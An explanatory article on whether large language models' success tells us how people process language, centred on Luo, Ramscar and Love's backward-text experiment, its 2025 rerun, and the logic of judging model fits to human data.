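# Does the success of language models tell us how people process language? The argument from transformer flexibility

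## What does it mean to treat a language model as a model of human language processing?

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large collections of text, write fluently and form the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Cognitive scientists have found that their probabilities and internal states also help to predict how long people take to read a word and how the brain responds to it. Some researchers take this as evidence that the human mind handles language in a similar way. Luo, Ramscar and Love objected in 2024 that the neural network design behind LLMs can learn almost any structured data, including text that runs backward, so its success with language is weak evidence of human-like mechanisms.

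### Predicting the next word

Most English speakers would expect *blue* or *clear* after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", but not *refrigerator*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use this example in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, to introduce language models, which assign probabilities to possible next words. A bigram model, one of the simplest kinds, sets a word's probability to the proportion of times it followed the previous word in a collection of text. In 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley, California, *want* followed *I* about a third of the time, and *English* followed *want* about once in 900 times.

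An LLM does the same job with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers call this next-token prediction, and they don't give the network a dictionary or rules of grammar.

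Surprisal measures how unexpected a word was under a given model:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

The unit is the bit. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and a word that the model treats as certain has none. Perplexity summarises a model's performance on a whole text:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token)

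The Berkeley counts give these values for the sentence *I want English food*:

| Next item | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| I (as first word) | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| English | 0.0011 | 9.83 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The average is 3.0 bits, so the perplexity is 2³, or about 8. This means the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely words at every step. *English* alone accounts for about two thirds of the total surprisal. With *Chinese* in its place, a more common request in Berkeley, the perplexity drops to about 5.6. Researchers compare models by their perplexity on text that was not in the training data, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

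### What attention does

A bigram model uses only the previous word to predict the next one. But in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the choice between *are* and *is* depends on *keys*, four words earlier. The transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's LLMs, handles such dependencies through an operation called attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where *it* refers to the chicken. If the last word were *wide*, *it* would refer to the road.

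Each token enters the network as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention computes a new vector for the token at position i as a weighted sum over that token and all the tokens before it:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for every position j up to and including i

The weight αᵢⱼ is the share that token j contributes. To find it, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors. The query vector represents the token in need of context, the key vector represents it as a possible source of context, and the value vector vⱼ is what token j would contribute. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. At the word *it*, sensible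 weights favour *chicken* and *road*, because the sentence so far does not settle which one *it* refers to.

The original transformer ran eight such operations side by side on vectors of 512 numbers. A transformer stacks roughly a dozen to a hundred layers of this kind, each of which also has a small network that processes every token's vector separately. It then converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. No term in these equations is specific to language, so the vectors could also represent musical notes or pixels.

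### Three meanings of "success"

Researchers who call language models successful may mean that the models perform tasks well, match human behaviour or match neural data, and they often switch between these meanings when they argue about the mind.

Task success is doing a language task well. A common test of grammar gives a model a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to *are* and *is* as the next word. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report such results for GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular subject. People score 85% on the task. Current systems can do far more than this, such as hold long, coherent conversations.

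Behavioural fit is how accurately a model predicts what people do, including their hesitations and mistakes. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) tested three small transformers on 3,085 unfinished sentences that volunteers had completed. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people wrote *hive*, *swarm*, *bee* and *nest*. The paper compared the share of people who gave each word with the probability each model assigned to it. The best rank correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that people and model ranked the words in the same order, and the agreement was worse for words that few people chose.

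Reading time is a more common yardstick. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that a word is harder to process the higher its surprisal. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, writes the claim as a straight line:

difficulty = a × surprisal + b

where a is a positive constant and b is a baseline that depends on the context. Researchers take the surprisal values from a language model, measure difficulty by how long readers spend on each word, and check how well the line fits.

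Neural fit is how well a language model's internal activations predict human brain activity. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, run the same text through the model, and fit a linear map from its activations to the recordings. They then test how well the map predicts recordings that they held back. Futrell and Mahowald cite such results from the brain's language areas as a reason to expect that LLMs will teach us something about people. They also draw on vision science, where a network built to recognise objects turned out to have layers resembling successive stages of the primate visual system, though they grant that the picture is less clear for language.

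A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran (2023), in *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism*, describe a word-prediction model that made about as many agreement errors as people overall but in different places, with relative clauses raising the model's error rate but not people's. They also observe that transformers outperform recurrent neural networks, an older design that takes in words one at a time, as people do, and lacks the transformer's nearly unlimited access to earlier words. A model that performs better is therefore not necessarily more like a human reader. The computational linguist Philip Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, calls the opposite assumption the "argument from amazingness", which holds that the systems do something so human so well that they must work as humans do inside.

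### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns the physical machinery. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to both minds and LLMs. For the sentence about the chicken that was too tired, the three levels are roughly as follows.

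| Level | A person | A transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem? | Work out what the sentence means, including what *it* refers to | Give accurate probabilities for the next token |
| Algorithmic: by what steps? | Perhaps store the nouns in memory and retrieve the one that suits *it*; perhaps build a syntax tree first | Weight and sum the vectors of earlier tokens, layer after layer |
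| Implementation: in what hardware? | Neurons | Units and weights, which run on computer chips |

The two columns differ even in the top row, because prediction and understanding are different goals. They overlap, since a reader who knows what *it* refers to can better predict *tired*, but the goal of prediction affects how a model behaves. Ku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a model from 2023, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text.

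Most defenders of surprisal theory place it at the computational level, meaning that the theory relates a word's difficulty to its probability and leaves open how the mind arrives at that probability. Quite different procedures can produce nearly the same probabilities. Two of the transformers that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tested, GPT-2 and Pythia, gave final probabilities that correlated at 0.92. But when the researchers read off the probabilities at each intermediate layer, GPT-2's shifted abruptly at the last step, while Pythia's rose gradually. If two transformers can agree so closely in their output and still differ in their steps, we can infer little about a person's steps from a much looser agreement between that person and a transformer.

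In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) regard LLM probabilities as a much more accurate revival of an approach from the 1960s, when researchers tried to explain the difficulty of a sentence by the number of grammatical transformations in its derivation. That approach, the Derivational Theory of Complexity, became a cautionary example in textbooks, although some of its findings about which constructions are harder have lasted. In Nair and Phillips's view, the probabilities show which words are predictable, but psycholinguists still have to find out how people process those words as they arrive.

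### Tool, model and theory

A psychologist who wants to know whether unexpected words slow readers down needs a probability for each word. An LLM can supply it as a tool, and the psychologist need not believe that the LLM resembles a reader. Houghton and colleagues recommend LLMs for this purpose because counts of long word sequences are too sparse to yield good estimates. However, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues warn against treating the probabilities of different LLMs as interchangeable.

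According to Resnik, a model of the mind must generalise and predict, as any theory must, but its parts and their relations must also correspond to parts and relations in the mind. He compares this to choosing laboratory animals. Cancer researchers prefer mice because mice share the relevant tumour-causing pathways with humans, and influenza researchers prefer ferrets because of their lungs. In each case, biologists had already established the shared mechanism. Resnik finds no comparable evidence for LLMs at any of Marr's levels, and recommends using them only as tools.

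Futrell and Mahowald use the phrase "model system" more loosely, to mean a system that researchers can open up and experiment on. Such a system shows one way to learn and represent linguistic structure, and so suggests hypotheses about the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, separate the two standards with terms from the philosophy of science. A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, and a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that in fact produces it. They argue that LLMs already offer how-possibly explanations of human language, but not yet how-actually explanations.

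Calling an LLM a theory of language is yet another claim. Linguists expect a theory to state general principles that explain why some sentences are grammatical and others are not, and why human languages vary as they do. An LLM contains no such principles in a form that people can read. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi nevertheless argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that LLMs implement "genuine theories of language", with representations of both syntax and meaning.

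### The positions in the debate

Piantadosi's paper is the best-known statement of the view that language models can replace much of linguistic theory, in particular Noam Chomsky's theory that people are born with knowledge of grammar. Suzuki and Sugawara call this view eliminativism.

At the other extreme, Chomsky, Johan Bolhuis, Jordan Kodner and their colleagues consider LLMs irrelevant to explaining human language. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis and colleagues (2025) call LLMs "useless for linguistics". They argue that LLMs are probabilistic systems that need vast amounts of text, whereas human language rests on a computational system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought.

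Futrell, Mahowald and the philosopher Raphaël Millière take a middle position: LLMs are informative about how people might learn and process language, but they do not replace linguistic theory. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article in July 2026 with 25 commentaries, including Resnik's and *Across the levels of analysis* (2026) by Nair and Phillips. Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), repeats that linguistic theory contains the best available account of what speakers know about their language.

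Scholars who consider LLMs irrelevant give different reasons. Some point to differences between LLMs and people in architecture and amount of training data. Others argue that neural networks can approximate nearly any pattern, so the fact that they learned language is uninformative. Luo, Ramscar and Love's flexibility argument starts from the same observation, but one can accept their argument and still use LLMs as tools or as demonstrations of what a learner can do.

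## What is the flexibility argument, and what did the backward-text experiment find?

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) noted that transformers are successful but learn from text alone, whereas people learn what words mean by using them in the world. They proposed that a transformer is a general learning machine and that human language is one of many kinds of pattern it can master. To test this, they trained transformers on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, and compared them with transformers trained on the same papers in the normal order.

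### The argument in four steps

Luo and colleagues give their argument in running prose. In numbered form, it has two premises and two inferences:

1. A transformer can learn to predict any data that has enough structure.
2. Human language is data of this kind.
3. So a transformer trained on enough text will succeed with language whether or not it works the way people do.
4. So its success with language is weak evidence that it works the way people do.

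The evidence for premise 1 is that transformers also succeed outside language, in fields such as weather prediction and protein design. The premise requires "enough structure" because randomly shuffling the words of every sentence leaves no rule of word order for any learner to find. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that language models learned systematically altered versions of English as long as the meaning survived, and that larger models learned them better.

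Taken literally, premise 1 is still too strong. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that an algorithm that learns some kinds of data well must learn others badly. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that transformers learn a wide range of data unlike human language. If they do, we don't have to assume a human-like mechanism to explain why they learn language too.

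Luo and colleagues support premise 2 with research on prediction. The ability to predict appears early in children, and languages may have become predictable because communication requires predictability. A machine built to predict the next token should therefore behave like people in some respects, even if it works by different steps.

The move from step 3 to step 4 relies on the principle that an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. If a transformer would write fluent English with or without a human-like mechanism, its fluent English is weak evidence that it has one.

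Related arguments are older than the 2024 paper. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject these arguments, compare them to a complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets around a stationary Earth. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so astronomers can learn nothing about how planets really move from their accuracy. Critics of LLMs hold that the same is true of neural networks and language.

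### A modest conclusion and a stronger one

Step 4 concludes only that a transformer's success is weak evidence that it processes language as people do. It does not imply that transformers work differently from people. Luo and colleagues write that a flexible learner may or may not converge with human abilities, depending on its training. A transformer trained on ordinary English could therefore have acquired some human-like processing steps.

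The four steps do not establish the stronger claim, suggested by the epicycle comparison, that LLMs show nothing about cognition. That claim also requires everything else researchers can observe about an LLM to be as uninformative as its success, including which mistakes it makes, what its internal states represent and how much data it needed. For example, if a transformer learned a rule of grammar from the amount of speech that a small child hears, this would count against the claim that children could not learn the rule without innate knowledge of it, even if the transformer learned it in a quite different way.

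Luo and colleagues mostly keep to the modest version of the argument. In their abstract, they recommend "caution" in treating linguistic success as evidence of human-like mechanisms. In their discussion, they go further and call LLMs "problematic models of human cognition" because they are so general. They reason that memory, social contact and the need to process speech in real time all constrain people, and that a learner without these constraints will not show their effects. This is a reason to doubt that transformers are good stand-ins for human learners, though we might still learn something from them.

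### How the experiment worked

Luo and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 design from scratch, so the networks had no earlier exposure to ordinary English. They used three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million weights. The data were neuroscience abstracts and articles published between 2002 and 2022, about 1.3 billion tokens in all, and the team held back 10% for testing.

Luo and colleagues reversed the text character by character for half of the models, so that *midbrain hub* became *buh niarbdim*. Most earlier studies had reversed the order of words or tokens and left the spelling intact. Because an ordinary tokenizer would cut reversed words into odd fragments, they trained a new one for each direction, both with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

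They then tested all six models on BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, after the training data ended. For each abstract, neuroscientists had written a coherent altered version with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the original. In an earlier study, 171 neuroscience experts had taken the test online.

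Luo and colleagues computed each model's perplexity on both versions of an abstract and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, so the models did not answer any questions. If the original had a perplexity of 1.5 and the altered version 2.2, the model scored a point. The backward models received the abstracts in reverse.

### What it found

The backward models scored slightly higher on BrainBench, but the difference was not significant (F(1,2) = 2.77, p = .238). Larger models did better in both directions (p = .046), with the smallest matching the human experts and the largest beating them.

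At all three sizes, the backward models had clearly higher perplexity than the forward models, both on the held-back papers and on the original BrainBench abstracts. A model with higher perplexity can still choose correctly, because the score depends only on which of two nearly identical texts has the lower perplexity. Luo and colleagues suggest that languages evolved for listeners who hear words in order, which would make text a little harder to predict in reverse.

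The researchers also asked whether models and people found the same items hard. For people, they measured an item's difficulty by the share of experts who got it right. For a model, they subtracted its perplexity on the original abstract from its perplexity on the altered one, so a large positive difference meant an easy item. The average rank correlation between models was 0.69, regardless of training direction. Between models and people it was only 0.09. The correlation with people was significantly higher for forward models (0.13) than for backward models (0.05; t(2) = 20.85, p = .002).

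The low correlation with people supports the flexibility argument more directly than the accuracy scores do. Even the forward models, trained on text in the order people read it, matched or beat the experts, but the items that were difficult for the models were largely different from those that were difficult for the experts.

### Why reversal should cost nothing in principle

Probability theory makes it much less surprising that a model can learn from backward text. In an invented example that is not from any of the papers, a language has only three sentences: *the dog*, which speakers use half the time, and *a dog* and *a cat*, which they use a quarter of the time each.

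A learner reading forwards must first predict *the* or *a*. These are equally likely, so the first word carries 1 bit. After *the*, the next word is always *dog*, which carries 0 bits. After *a*, it is *dog* or *cat* with equal probability, which carries 1 bit. Since *a* occurs half the time, the second word carries 0.5 bits on average.

A learner who reads backwards starts with *dog*, with probability three quarters, or *cat*, with probability one quarter, so the first word read carries 0.811 bits on average. After *cat*, the remaining word is always *a*. After *dog*, it is *the* two thirds of the time and *a* one third of the time. Averaged over all sentences, the second word read carries 0.689 bits.

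| Sentence | Share of speech | Surprisal forwards (bits) | Surprisal backwards (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | 1/2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.415 + 0.585 = 1 |
| a dog | 1/4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.415 + 1.585 = 2 |
| a cat | 1/4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Average | | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.811 + 0.689 = 1.5 |

The total is 1.5 bits in both directions. This holds for any language and any fixed order of reading, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved. The probability of each word given the words already read is a ratio:

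P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = P(w₁ … wᵢ) / P(w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

When we multiply these ratios along a text, the numerator of each cancels the denominator of the next, leaving only the probability of the whole text. That probability does not depend on where the reader started, so neither does the perplexity.

If a learner has no preference for one direction, reversing a passage should not change its overall perplexity. BrainBench scores models by the perplexity of whole passages, so such a learner should do equally well on reversed text. The experiment therefore tests whether a transformer has a built-in preference for forward text strong enough to affect its choices.

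The two learners can assign different surprisals to the same word even when their totals are equal. In *the dog*, for example, *dog* has a surprisal of 0 bits forwards and 0.415 bits backwards. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore make different predictions about where readers slow down.

Equal totals also don't guarantee that both directions are equally easy to learn. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives an example from arithmetic. If a text lists two prime numbers followed by their product, a forward model has to multiply the primes, while a backward model has to factor the product, which is much harder for large numbers.

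Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that training on a text and on its reversal should produce indistinguishable learning curves. The proof does not establish this. It reverses both the text and the direction in which the network may attend, so the network still reads the words in their original order. The proof therefore leaves open how well a network learns when it has to start from the end of the text.

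### Weak points in the design

The experiment compared only six models, so it had little chance of detecting a difference in accuracy. With 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, F must exceed 18.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The reported F was 2.77, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a backward advantage 3.6 times as large as the observed one to a forward advantage 1.6 times as large. The title's claim that LLMs perform "equivalently" in both directions is therefore stronger than the statistics support. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then rule out anything larger.

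BrainBench also measures knowledge of neuroscience rather than language processing. The two versions of an abstract share most of their words, so the surprisal from grammar and ordinary vocabulary is similar in both, and the choice depends on a few words about the result. A backward model that does well on BrainBench may or may not be good at subject-verb agreement. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn this knowledge from backward text, but it provides less evidence about grammar, which is what linguists mostly argue about.

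The perplexities are hard to compare because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, and the two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model's total surprisal over a passage is 100 bits. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 20 tokens, the average is 5 bits and the perplexity is 32. If another cuts it into 25 tokens, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. The two vocabularies also had only 66.4% of their tokens in common after correction for reversed spelling. GPT-4 classed 27% of the backward tokenizer's vocabulary as neuroscience terms, against 25.4% of the forward tokenizer's, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the backward models on BrainBench. If it did, it could have hidden a real drop in performance caused by reversal.

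Forward models matched human difficulty slightly better than backward models did (correlations of 0.13 and 0.05), which is weak evidence against the paper's main message. If the order of the text made no difference to how a model performs, both kinds of model should resemble people equally. A defender of LLMs could read the gap as a sign that training on text in its natural order makes a model a little more human-like, though both correlations are close to zero.

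Finally, no person took the test on reversed text. The experts read normal abstracts, and the claim that people could not learn from reversed text rests on general knowledge of human limits. Some related evidence comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, which estimated the predictability of English by having people guess letters. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, people who guessed backwards found it "subjectively much more difficult" but scored "only slightly poorer". However, these people already knew English, whereas the human counterpart of a transformer trained from scratch on backward text would be a child who had only ever heard reversed speech.

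### The 2025 rerun

The bibliographic database dblp lists Luo and colleagues' 2024 paper only as a preprint. The closest thing to a replication came in 2025, when three of the authors and the mathematician Xinyi Xu repeated the experiment and listed errors in the group's earlier work.

One was the pair of tokenizers, and another was a missing start marker. Without a marker, a model has nothing from which to predict the first token, so it doesn't assign that token a probability. The forward total then leaves out the first token of a passage and the backward total leaves out the last, so the two totals cover different words. In the three-sentence language above, the forward total would drop to 0.5 bits and the backward total to 0.689, and reversed text would seem harder to predict when it isn't.

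For the rerun, the researchers trained 27 GPT-2 models on the same corpus, at the same three sizes. They trained nine on forward text, nine on backward text, and nine on permuted text, in which the tokens of every 1,024-token window were scrambled in the same way. Each group of nine had three models of each size, trained from different random starting points.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|
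| Forward and backward models | 6 | 18 |
| What the researchers reversed | Characters | Tokens |
| Tokenizer | One for each direction | One, trained on normal text |
| Start marker | No | Yes |
| Effect of direction on BrainBench accuracy | F = 2.77, p = .238 | F = 1.87, p = .193 |
| Correlation with human difficulty, forward | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with human difficulty, backward | 0.05 | 0.10 |
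| Correlation among models | 0.69 | 0.74 |

In a rerun with three times as many models, direction again made no significant difference to accuracy. The forward models' closer match with human difficulty, which had counted slightly against the flexibility argument, was no longer significant (p = .342). The models' correlation with people remained low. The rerun was a milder test in one respect, because it reversed the order of tokens but left the spelling within them intact.

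Forward models still had slightly lower perplexity than backward models, and the gap grew with size, from 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. An ideal learner would have the same perplexity in either direction, so this gap reflects how transformers learn. Perplexity on the permuted text was more than two standard deviations above that on forward text at every size, although an ideal learner would do equally well on this order too. Luo and colleagues could not test the permuted models on BrainBench, because the abstracts do not always fill the 1,024-token window.

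They traced the difference to attention. Forward and backward models both gave a lot of weight to neighbouring tokens and to those at the far end of the window, whereas the permuted models developed other patterns. Reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, so words that belong together stay close, but permutation scatters them. Transformers therefore have a bias towards related words being near each other, which suits both human language and backward text. This makes reversal a rather easy test of the claim that transformers can learn any structured data.

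In *Backwards Compatible*, a blog post on the rerun, Luo and Love (2025) nevertheless repeat that LLMs are perhaps "general learning machines" and add that the models learned "to some extent" even from shuffled text. The perplexities support the claim about shuffled text, but they also show limits to how general the models' learning is.

### Other studies of reversed text

Most other comparisons have found that models learn reversed text almost as well as forward text. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a transformer with about 405 million weights on web text. Its loss (the average surprisal per token, in natural-log units) was 2.88 for forward English and 2.902 for backward English, a difference of 0.76%, compared with 2.65% for French. Loss was slightly lower for forward text in all eight languages they studied, and the gap grew when the model could use a longer context.

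In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta. When they trained its architecture from scratch, the losses on forward and reversed text were almost identical, in English and in other languages. When they instead continued training the finished model, which had already learned forward text, its loss on reversed text started high, fell quickly and stayed above the forward loss. Adult readers are more like the finished model, which is one reason to be careful about comparing their trouble with backward text to how easily a network learns it from scratch.

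*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its small GPT-2 models reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural English and 1.81 on reversed English, which is 2.19 times as high. By the paper's figures, training lasted only about 140 to 170 steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a gap of about 1% for English after training on billions of tokens, so the much larger gap here probably reflects the small scale of the experiment more than what a transformer can learn.

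### How others have used the result

Two commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article cite the 2024 experiment, and neither mentions the rerun. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis and colleagues write that LLMs "did not distinguish" between normal and reversed English. From this and other studies, they conclude that LLMs are "uninformative" about the cognitive structures children use to acquire language. The experiment does not support this strong conclusion. The models did distinguish the two kinds of text, since perplexity was higher for reversed text at every size. Even if they had not, other things about them could still be informative.

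Bowers and Mitchell argue, more narrowly, that LLMs are not an adequate model of human language learning. As evidence, they cite this experiment and others in which LLMs learned languages that break the rules of human ones. They think LLMs lack the inductive biases that help children learn. Their conclusion is closer to what Luo and colleagues say, but it depends on the disputed claim that people could not learn reversed text as a language.

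Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can be informative for linguistics even if it isn't limited to possible human languages. They would rather ask which languages a model learns easily and which it struggles to learn, because the pattern reveals its inductive biases. In a small example from the 2025 rerun, transformers lose little performance when text runs backwards and a great deal when its words are scattered. This suggests that keeping related words close together helps a learner, whether or not it resembles people in other ways.

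## What does a good fit show when the model could have fitted almost anything?

The flexibility argument applies to transformers a problem that affects every model with adjustable parts. With enough of them, a model can match almost any observations, so the match says little about whether the model is correct. Take the curve

y = a + bx + cx² + dx³

where a researcher may choose a, b, c and d freely. For any four points on a graph, as long as no two share an x value, some choice of the four numbers gives a curve that passes exactly through them. A researcher who finds this curve for four measurements has learned nothing about the process behind them, since four random points would have allowed an equally perfect fit. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers and misses most sets of four points, so a close fit is more informative.

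### When a fit is persuasive

For decades, psychologists supported mathematical theories by showing that the theories closely fitted the data. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) called this a mistake. They argued that, to judge a fit, a reader needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are, and how likely other outcomes were.

Suppose volunteers learn a list of words and recall half as many after a week as after a minute. If a theory of forgetting has settings that allow recall to rise, fall or stay level, this result doesn't support it, because any result would have fitted. A theory that allows only a fall by half could have been contradicted. But if the experiment had ten volunteers and the true fall could be anything from 10% to 90%, the data can't distinguish this theory from its rivals. And a theory that says only that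 people don't remember more after a week than after a minute gains little support from the result, because nobody expected otherwise.

Vanpaemel (2020) writes in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a fit is persuasive if the theory could plausibly have failed the test. Roberts later summarized his and Pashler's logic in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, on the website Science 2.0: "A too-flexible theory can fit anything." Roberts and Pashler also wrote that they knew of no theory that owed its support mainly to good fits and had led to demonstrable progress, but that historical claim is harder to check than their logic.

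Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make this objection to a transformer called Centaur. Its developers took a language model with 70 billion weights and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. Orr and colleagues reply that established theories of cognition rule out some results. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or memories of events to become easier to retrieve as time passes. They expect Centaur could learn either pattern if it were in the training data, so by Roberts and Pashler's standard its success with real data is weak support for it as a theory of the mind.

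### From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

Even a precise and surprising fit leaves a gap between what a system does and how it does it. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for this gap in the work of researchers who compare neural networks with brains, and rewrote their typical arguments in formal logic. If P stands for "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data" and Q for "the model does what people do", the argument is:

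If P, then Q. P is true. Therefore, Q is true.

The argument's form is valid, but Guest and Martin reject the premise that if a model's data correlate with people's, the model does what people do, because systems that work differently can produce the same data. Researchers can defend only the reverse, that if a model does what people do, its data will correlate with theirs. Using that premise and a correlation to conclude that the model does what people do is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Similarly, a letter posted in Paris has a French stamp, but a letter with a French stamp may come from Lyon.

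Guest and Martin illustrate the point with two clocks that have identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the time, but nobody can learn how the digital one works by opening the clockwork one. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In 1988 the psychologist Dominic Massaro raised a closely related worry about neural networks, observing that a single network could simulate results that implied mutually exclusive psychological processes. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, compare language models to aeroplanes, which fly but don't help us much in understanding how birds do.

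Guest and Martin also found that researchers treat successes and failures unequally. Under "if P, then Q", a model that does not do what people do cannot correlate with human data. Yet researchers rarely give up on a model when it fails. When an image-recognition network labels a panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that no person can see, researchers usually say that it needs better training or an extra component, and they still count the earlier correlations as evidence. If researchers count matches in a model's favour and excuse mismatches, their research programme is flexible in Roberts and Pashler's sense, even if the model is not.

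Matches still have some value as evidence despite this criticism. Scientists often reason from evidence to its best explanation, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that such reasoning has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. A doctor who infers measles from a rash may be wrong, but the rash is still evidence. Guest and Martin ask that facts about the subject support the inference. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of a pure element can generalise to other samples because the element is uniform, but the same inference fails for wax, which varies in composition. For language models, researchers would need to know whether the ways of producing human-like behaviour are similarly uniform or vary widely.

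### How much should a match raise confidence?

Probability theory replaces the question of whether a match proves a shared mechanism with the question of how much more likely the match is if the mechanism is shared:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanism)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely as not to share a human mechanism, and then tests whether the model matches people on some measure. The probabilities in the table are invented.

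| P(match), same mechanism | P(match), different mechanism | Likelihood ratio of a match | Confidence in same mechanism after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

In the top row, the alternative is a flexible learner that would probably have matched people anyway, so the match raises confidence from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. In the bottom row, a model with a different mechanism would rarely match, so the same match raises confidence to 90%. The dispute about language models is largely over which row they belong in.

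The top row also shows why it is a mistake to excuse failures. When a match is likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, a mismatch changes confidence much more than a match does. Researchers also can't easily make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. Ten independent matches with a ratio of 1.125 would raise confidence to about 76%, but the matches are not independent, because a model that predicts reading times in one experiment will probably predict them in the next.

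The middle row applies to tests that check only the direction of an effect, which a model could get right half the time by chance. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, in which people respond when an item in a series matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Some items are lures, which repeat an earlier item at the wrong distance. Like people, the models responded more often to lures than to control items. But they also responded far more often than people did to ordinary items that called for no response. A test of direction alone would have recorded a match, but these errors suggest a different process. Some of the difference may come from the format, since people did the original versions of the tasks.

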